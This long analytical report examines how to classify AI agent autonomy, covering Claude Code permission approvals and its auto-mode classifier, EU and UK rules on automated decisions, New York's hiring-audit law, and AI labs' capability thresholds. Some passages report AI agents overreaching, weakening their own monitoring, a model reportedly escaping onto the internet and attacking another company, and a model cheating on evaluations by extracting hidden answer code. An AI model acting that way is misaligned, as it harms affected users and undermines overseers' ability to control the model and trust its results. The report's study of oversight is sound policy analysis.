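Other evidence for the gap is somewhat stronger. The longest turns lengthened steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that growing trust or more ambitious tasks also contributed. Inside Anthropic, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude itself judged whether the tasks succeeded, and Anthropic's staff are not typical users.

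Users may have good reason to leave this gap and keep checking on the model, since a model with a 50% chance of finishing a five-hour task also has a 50% chance of failing. Opus 4.5 would have the same rating everywhere under a capability-based definition, but under an oversight-based one its rating would change whenever a user switched modes.

People also keep some kinds of control longer than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, with Claude again doing the labelling. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which commands to run. Each message set off about ten actions overall, about twelve for experts and five for novices. An expert who directs the plan closely may therefore leave more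 individual actions unsupervised than a novice.

### Why a 93% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Anthropic links this to approval fatigue, in which people facing many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove careless review, because most requests are probably harmless. If 98% are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 98%. The invented figures below describe two people who each receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful.

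| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Harmless requests refused | 52 of 980 | 69 of 980 |
| Approval rate | 93% | 93% |

Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were harmful, but asking people how they review gives some indication. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was nearly the same, 61%, among those who carefully reviewed the agent's code. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, so it shouldn't be mistaken for growing trust.

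Even an attentive person may be unable to judge a request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Approving a short, routine-looking command can authorise a whole script that the user has never read.

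The most direct test is to plant a harmful request and count how many people refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a practice environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

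This is much stronger evidence of poor review than the 93% figure. The refusal rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. However, the testers weren't working on their own projects and might have been more careful if their own files had been at stake. Yan's participants did far better, blocking 59.6% of overreach when they decided on every action, but their prompts were in plain language and bad requests were much more common.

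By August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts but rejecting 39% of Claude's plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more. That may be true, but users also ask for changes to a plan by rejecting it, so many of those rejections were probably ordinary editing.

### Auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced a middle path between frequent prompts and no checks at all. In auto mode, a classifier, which here is an AI model that decides whether to allow or block an action, takes over most of the user's approval decisions. It works in four steps:

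1. Claude proposes an action. Routine ones, such as reading a file in the project, go ahead without review.
2. For most other actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and a record of what Claude has done. It doesn't see Claude's explanations, so Claude can't talk it into a bad decision.
3. A quick check errs on the side of blocking. If it objects, the classifier considers the action again, this time reasoning through it before deciding.
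4. If the classifier still objects, Claude Code blocks the action and tells Claude why, and Claude looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Suppose a user asks Claude to "clean up old branches" (outdated versions of the code), and Claude prepares to delete branches from a shared server. The classifier should block the deletion because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

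In the first published results, auto mode blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overreached and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The quick check alone would have missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the slower check increased the misses but greatly reduced needless blocks, a tradeoff Anthropic accepted.

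The 17% is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had consented to.

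Auto mode's measured miss rate depends heavily on the test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found that auto mode missed 81.0% of overreaching actions on deliberately ambiguous tasks. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to a different workload and do not see the two figures as contradictory.

Anthropic wrote that the classifier could be a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action, and that it shouldn't simply replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. But by mid-2026, many users weren't reviewing every action. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules that allowed some commands in advance.

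### The comparison with human approvers

Anthropic also ran the classifier on the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943, less than one percentage point more than auto mode alone.

Anthropic sells the product and paid for the study. In a post on his technology blog, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't make them safe, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about resistance to deliberate attacks.

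Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting data from a working product, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. An AI model graded the harm, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions for more trivial reasons, auto mode would look safer than it was.

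On 14 August Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and by November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations whose accounts are set up for American health privacy law.

This changes how far the February study applies to current users. At the time, Claude Code asked new users to approve most actions, and they adopted automatic approval gradually. New users now start without most of those prompts, before gaining the experience that Anthropic thinks helps people know when to interrupt. Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic called such stops an important kind of oversight and found that on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

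Anthropic has also advised governments not to require human approval of every action, arguing that this adds friction without necessarily adding safety. It thinks they should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. The experiment with paid testers supports the advice about approval, but the ability to monitor and intervene is a demanding standard for auto mode's own users. The self-driving company Nuro, for example, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has finished code to review by morning. If nobody watches the agents overnight, nobody can intervene. Reviewing the code doesn't fully make up for that, because an agent that reads a password file or sends data elsewhere may leave no trace in the code.

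### Classing an agent whose approver is a machine

The documentation says that in auto mode the classifier "reviews actions instead of you". If approval means consent by a person, auto mode removes it for most actions. An oversight-based definition would then group auto mode with bypass mode, in which nearly everything runs unchecked, and both would count as more autonomous than Manual mode.

That ranking doesn't match the risk. The agent in the earlier example would cause $100,000 of expected harm over 1,000 actions if nobody checked them. With the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment, that falls to $86,400 in Manual mode and $11,000 in auto mode. People may also give their agents more work in auto mode, which would add to the harm, but in this example the agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many actions before auto mode led to more harm than Manual mode. Manual mode would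 be the safer of the two if the reviewer caught more than 89% of harmful actions.

A definition could avoid this by counting the classifier as an approver, but an agent would then fall into a lower autonomy class even if its classifier allowed everything. An "approve all" button would have the same effect, except that a user would have to press it.

A user who clicks "approve" gives permission, even if the decision is unwise, whereas a classifier can only estimate whether the user has already given it. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors in that estimate. The classifier is also usually a Claude model, like the agent it reviews, so both may overlook some of the same problems.

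It therefore seems better to label auto mode as lacking human approval for most actions, and to report separately what the classifier catches and on which tests. This would describe people's role accurately without implying that auto mode is as dangerous as bypass mode. The catch rates would need regular updates because Anthropic keeps changing the classifier and its rules.

Claude Code users don't always fit just one of Feng and colleagues' user roles. A user who makes Claude Code ask before every upload is an approver for uploads. Without such a rule, the user is close to an observer but can still redirect Claude, which an observer can't. Wu and colleagues planned to ask developers about these five roles, but people who tried out the survey found the options hard to interpret, so the researchers switched to a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. They found that autonomy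 varied much more between developers than between types of work, so a single level for Claude Code would hide most of that variation.

The class can change during a session. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, the user becomes the approver again. Part of Yan's experiment tested a similar handover. A Claude model reviewed each action and passed the doubtful ones to 44 participants. It flagged all seven overreaching actions, but the participants approved 46% of them. Some may have been happy to let the assistant do a little extra, as they were entitled to be.

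## Automated decisions about people: European data law and New York's hiring law

Claude Code users can let a machine give approvals for them without taking on any particular legal duty, but organisations that automate decisions about people may not be able to do the same. In the European Union, a bank that lets software refuse loans by itself needs a legal ground for doing so and must usually let applicants contest the result. In New York City, an employer that lets software reject job applicants needs a yearly bias audit. Both duties depend on how much human judgment the organisation has removed, so an organisation can try to avoid them by keeping someone in the process, even if that person has no effect on the decisions.

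### Article 22 and token reviewers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of online recruiting without human intervention and the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

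Although the article describes a right, the EU's courts treat it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. It must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

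The definition depends mainly on approval, because a decision isn't solely automated if a person really considers it before it takes effect. European data protection regulators say in their guidance that a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies a computer-generated profile without influencing the result. A lender therefore can't avoid the definition by paying a clerk to click "confirm" on every refusal, although a literal reading of "solely" would allow this. For the review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also expect organisations to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage.

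This is a direct attempt to deal with nominal oversight, which the SAE levels and the Pentagon's categories largely leave out. It is hard to enforce from outside, however, since a reviewer with the right job title and the whole file on screen may still not read it. The regulators set no minimum for how often a reviewer must disagree with the software, and a low rate of disagreement wouldn't prove carelessness, just as Claude Code users' 93% approval rate doesn't.

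Courts can examine whether the employees said to have made a decision really made it. Uber dismissed several drivers after its systems flagged possible fraud, and argued that employees on its risk team had made the decisions. A district court in Amsterdam accepted this argument in 2021. In April 2023 the city's appeal court disagreed, finding that the employees' involvement had been little more than symbolic. The drivers needed two rounds of litigation to establish this because only Uber knew what its employees had done.

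### The SCHUFA judgment

An organisation can also split a decision between two companies, with one calculating and the other deciding. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells businesses a score that predicts how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information to its business partners, who made the decisions.

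If that was right, SCHUFA had made no decision to which Article 22 could apply. The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

The CJEU considered three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. On the effect, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a bank refuses a loan "in almost all cases" if the applicant's score is too low. They also held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. Calculating a score is therefore itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it, and the agency must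 satisfy Article 22.

The judges rejected SCHUFA's argument mainly because it would have left a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, OQ could have demanded an explanation from the lender, which generally doesn't know how the agency calculates its scores. The agency, which does know, wouldn't have owed her one. The judges saw a risk that the law would be circumvented.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, considered it less clear that a score can be called a decision, and noted that the ruling depended heavily on the Wiesbaden court's description of lenders' habits. That leaves some room for argument in later cases. After the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive. If some lenders do treat it that way, the same score might count as an automated decision at one bank but not at another.

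The ruling still makes token human approval much less useful for avoiding the law. Suppose a bank's software refuses 1,000 applicants with low scores, and the bank then hires a loan officer who lets 980 of the refusals stand. Under a literal reading of "solely", the refusals no longer count as automated decisions. Under the SCHUFA test, calculating the score still counts as one, because the score determines almost every outcome. The test can't distinguish an officer who read all 1,000 files from one who read none. That matters less here than it would in a safety rule, because an applicant needs an explanation of the score in either case.

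A later case shows how the classification helps the person affected. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). In February 2025 the CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret has to submit that part to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

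### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This makes the warning against token reviewers part of the law itself, at least in outline. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but with Parliament's approval ministers can make regulations specifying cases in which human involvement does or doesn't qualify.

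*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the London local government technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, says review should be timely, meaningful and competent. It also points out that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and that review can be a legal duty in its own right, including for many decisions outside that definition.

The reform also changed the consequences of the classification. Since 5 February 2026, British organisations have generally been free to automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards. They must inform the person affected, let that person make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention if the person wants it. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* describes this as a more flexible regime. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such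 as health records or ethnic origin.

This probably reduces the temptation to employ a token reviewer. A lender that once had to find an exception to a prohibition can now automate openly and deal with the minority of applicants who complain. But a human considers those applicants' cases only after the software has refused them, and no human approves the decisions about everyone else. Whether the people in that second group are worse off depends on how well the human approvers used to judge applications.

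The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions are "entirely automated" only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision. An officer who could intervene but never does would be enough to keep a decision out of this category, whereas a bank employee who behaved the same way might not count as meaningful involvement.

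### The attempt to rewrite the EU text

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the changes would turn the article from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something closer to a permission with conditions.

Several national governments also wanted to keep the prohibition. *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April working paper from the Council of the EU, describes a compromise that keeps it but makes the contract exception easier to use. If a bank could have a loan officer assess each application but prefers software, then on a strict reading automation isn't "necessary" for the contract. The compromise adds an explanatory passage stating that automation doesn't have to be the only possible way to make the decision. This would let more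 organisations lawfully remove the human without changing the meaning of "solely".

The governments agreed their negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), and the two sides can negotiate only after that. The original Article 22 was therefore still in force in early December 2026.

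### New York's hiring law and its narrow rules

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law in July 2023. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one.

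The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 200 of 400 men and 120 of 400 women, the rates are 50% and 30%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 0.6. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although it could face a claim under other laws.

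These duties apply only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". In ordinary English, a ranking that a recruiter consults all day would substantially assist them. The department's final rules, adopted in April 2023, are much narrower. They cover a tool only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion
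- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a human decision

| How an employer uses the score | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|
| Software rejects everyone who scores below 60 | Yes |
| The score counts for 40%, the interview for 30% and experience for 30% | Yes |
| The score and the interview count for 50% each | No, because neither has more weight |
| A recruiter reads the score along with the CV and follows no formula | Probably not |
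| A manager wants to hire someone, but a low score prevents it | Yes |

An employer can therefore avoid an audit by shifting a few percentage points of weight from the software's score to the interview, which might change hardly any of its hiring decisions. A score's formal weight is also a poor measure of its influence. Suppose the interview counts for 60% of a candidate's total and the software's score for 40%. If interview marks have a typical spread of 5 points and the software's scores a spread of 20, the interview typically moves a candidate's total by 3 points and the software moves it by 8, so the software largely decides who gets the job. New York's rules don't cover this arrangement, but the "draws strongly" test in SCHUFA could.

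The exemption can also leave recruiters without information they could use. A recruiter who knew that a tool's impact ratio for women was 0.6 might distrust its low scores for them. But if the recruiter's own judgment carries enough weight in the decision, the employer doesn't have to commission the audit that would reveal the ratio.

### What 391 employers published

Few employers have published the documents that New York's hiring law requires. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for them, as a job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

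These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not use hiring software, and others may have concluded that their recruiters' discretion puts their tools out of scope. An employer might also have commissioned an audit and unlawfully withheld the results. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The 18 audit reports would mean 90% compliance if only 20 of the 391 employers had tools covered by the law, but 9% if 200 did. The study can't determine which is closer, because employers decide for themselves whether they are covered and don't have to publish their reasons.

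Employers have a plausible motive for reading the definition narrowly. A published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost the employer far more than the city's fines. But this motive isn't evidence that any particular employer changed its weights or invented a role for a recruiter to escape an audit.

The city's enforcement hasn't produced much better information. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, found that the department had received only two complaints about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. Of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline, 75% didn't reach the right place. A candidate who receives no notice may never learn that software scored them, so an employer that ignores the law altogether is less likely to attract a complaint.

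The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. This is good evidence that the department's checks were weak. But these were only potential violations, and some could have been mistakes or disagreements about scope rather than attempts to evade the law.

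### Ben Green's case against relying on human oversight

Even with better enforcement, a human reviewer may be a poor substitute for the legal duties that no longer apply when one is involved. The legal and technology scholar Ben Green made this case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. He argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them. As a result, the policies make flawed or controversial systems seem acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and software companies shift the blame for errors onto front-line staff.

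Experiments support the first part of this. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had people recruited online predict how criminal defendants would behave if released before trial. Participants who saw a computer's risk score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the computer alone. They also responded to the score in a racially biased way, raising their risk estimates more for Black defendants.

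*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 people chose between job applicants, some of them using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, participants chose white and non-white applicants at about the same rate. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them in up to about 90% of cases. An employer could call reviewers like these decision-makers, and New York's rules might then exempt the tool from an audit, even though most of its bias would remain after their review.

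The participants in both experiments weren't doing their own jobs and knew little beyond what was on the screen. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reports more encouraging results from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had caused the county's software to display some incorrect risk scores. The workers didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which probably helped them notice when a score made no sense.

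Removing people can also be disastrous. Under its Robodebt scheme, Australia's government largely automated checks that its staff used to make. It compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported with an average calculated from their annual tax records, and demanded money back when the two didn't match. In 2020 it agreed to refund A$721 million. The averaging method was unlawful, so staff told to apply it would also have produced false debts, but more slowly, and some might have objected.

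Green's evidence is therefore strong against rules that waive a separate safeguard when a human reviewer is present, as Local Law 144 does with its audit. It is weaker against a right to human intervention after a refusal, because the applicant can bring new information, such as proof that a debt belonged to somebody else, and the reviewer has a specific complaint to investigate. That right can still be nominal if the reviewer has no time or is afraid to contradict the software.

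Green would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm and produce evidence that its proposed human oversight works, then submit both to democratic review. An employer could gather similar evidence by mixing 100 applications that the software had wrongly rejected into a recruiter's normal work and counting how many of those rejections the recruiter overturned. This would cost money, and somebody would first have to establish which rejections were wrong, which is harder in hiring than with a command that deletes a database. But even a rough count would be better evidence of human judgment than the percentage an employer writes next to "interview".

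## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

An employer in New York can avoid the duty to audit its hiring software by giving the interview slightly more weight. That wouldn't work if the duty depended on what the software could do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base their safety policies mainly on capability. Each company lists dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and plans stronger safeguards for models that acquire them. The most relevant ability here is doing AI research, because models that could replace a company's researchers might improve AI faster than people could deal with the risks.

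### Thresholds for automated AI research

The table paraphrases Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Its description of Google's safeguards follows a summary by ConductAtlas.

| Company and level | Threshold | Planned safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI doubles the pace of progress | Logs of all critical AI development work, better security, tests of the models' behaviour, published risk reports |
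| OpenAI, High | The model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Strong security, and safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 for several months | Safeguards during development, which stops until OpenAI has specified adequate ones |
| Google DeepMind | The model could do the work of any Google AI research team at a similar cost, or AI has substantially accelerated progress | High security, and a safety case that a governance body approves before release |

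These thresholds differ widely. A company whose rate of progress had doubled could meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical level. Google gives no figure for "substantially".

Anthropic defines doubling as making progress in one year that would previously have taken two. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, for ninefold growth overall. Doubling would mean achieving two years of that growth, roughly 81-fold, in one year. Making researchers twice as productive probably wouldn't be enough, because they also need computing power for experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that AI would have to speed up researchers' work tenfold to double overall progress.

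Several of these conditions depend on more than a model's ability. The pace of progress, for example, also depends on how a company uses its models. Anthropic has another threshold for AI systems that can act independently and deceive people to a moderate degree, but it applies only if people rely on them heavily and give them extensive access to sensitive assets. A model could therefore cross that threshold because Anthropic gave it more access, even if its abilities stayed the same. Anthropic's risk reports must also cover any internal model it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", which is partly a test of oversight.

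As a safeguard, Anthropic plans to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by both employees and models. Reaching the capability threshold would therefore lead to more audit, in the sense used for other systems.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do unaided is the time horizon, developed by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, without the helper used in Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation. METR fits a curve that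 predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

Suppose the curve for an invented agent is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *t*/2),

where *t* is the number of hours a person would need.

| Human working time | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 89% |
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The agent's 50% time horizon is two hours and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If the same curve held for very short tasks, its 99% horizon would be about 73 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. But anyone planning to leave an agent unchecked would want to know its 99% horizon.

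A two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can work alone for two hours. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An unattended calculator agent could run for a year and still have a horizon of seconds. The average also doesn't show how much success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

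METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at nearly five hours, twice GPT-5's. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. Of the 31 longest tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only five had measured human completion times.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the much longer tasks METR added in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

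The estimates also depend on the statistical methods used. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons, which cut some of them by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Moving from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A policy that required new safeguards after every tenfold increase would treat these very different improvements as equal.

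### The case for capability thresholds

A company can test a model's capabilities before release, but it can't yet know how customers will supervise the model, since some may read every request and others approve everything. If testing reveals dangerous abilities, the company can add safeguards or cancel the release. OpenAI's Critical level applies even earlier, during development.

Oversight is also much easier to remove than a trained model's abilities. A Claude Code user can switch off most approvals in seconds, so a model that counted as safe because a person approved its actions might not stay safe for long. Someone who stole a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, could run it at full capability without any of the company's approval prompts, monitoring or logs.

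A more capable model can also do more damage through the same gap in oversight. Suppose an approver misses 40% of harmful actions, and an agent attempts ten a year. If the agent can only corrupt files, causing $1,000 of damage each time, the expected harm is $4,000. If it can break into a customer's network and cause $1 million of damage each time, the expected harm is $4 million. Both agents have the same approver and the same level of autonomy under an oversight-based definition.

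Oversight can be lost without anyone choosing to withdraw it, since AI agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring. Capable models may also find gaps that nobody knew about. Fortune (2026) covered one such incident in July. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw in the company's code, got onto the open internet and attacked another company. Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision of its framework includes a level for "stealth and situational awareness", abilities that could help a model avoid being caught. A scale based only on the user's role does not cover oversight lost through the model's own actions.

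### The case against capability thresholds

Tests leave out much of what makes a deployed system useful or dangerous. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while ordinary work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% time horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimated that the companies' own work implied horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark figures were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

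The size of that gap is uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a different index rather than using METR's direct measurements, and because researchers may give agents some jobs that nobody could finish. But other evidence also suggests a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees.

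Capability thresholds may therefore be too cautious, but tests can also miss danger. A model gets the same score whether a company uses it to draft emails or lets it run the payroll, and whether the company runs one copy or 10,000. If each copy makes one serious mistake a year, 10,000 copies make 10,000 mistakes, and they may all make the same one on the same day.

Scores can also depend on decisions that an outsider can't easily check. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. For example, a model that completes 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30 would have a success rate of 70% if cheating counts as success, 50% if it counts as failure, and 62.5% if the evaluator leaves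 out the 20 tasks. METR disclosed how much the estimate depended on this choice, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before METR could publish it.

In some cases there is no outside evaluator. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (2026) points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 named external testers for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. It also says OpenAI never explains what it means by a "superhuman" research scientist. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly says that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgment with little external accountability.

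Companies can change the thresholds they write for themselves. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had decided the original threshold was too low to require them. It revised its research threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and admitted the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

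The July change covers a plausible case in which a chip shortage would have halved progress, but AI systems doing research keep it at the old rate. AI has then doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened, but the threshold isn't met because overall progress hasn't accelerated. That makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway improvement. It makes less sense as a measure of how much the company depends on AI, because a model that does half the research could sabotage it whatever the overall rate of progress.

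None of these changes proves that Anthropic was trying to avoid its own rules, and it makes sense to revise a threshold that no longer fits the risk. But a limit is less convincing when the company it binds can change it. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, which the board approves, and the same two people usually decide whether a risk assessment is adequate.

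After OpenAI's model escaped in July, there was a dispute over whether the incident met the company's threshold for a Critical cyber capability. Wildeford argued that if it didn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Fortune also reported the view that the threshold might require a more severe attack, such as one that gains deep control of an operating system. OpenAI has since used a more cautious standard for a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, announcing that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. This standard is harder to game than one requiring proof of danger, because weak or ambiguous tests count against the developer.

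### Anthropic's statement that it had met its threshold

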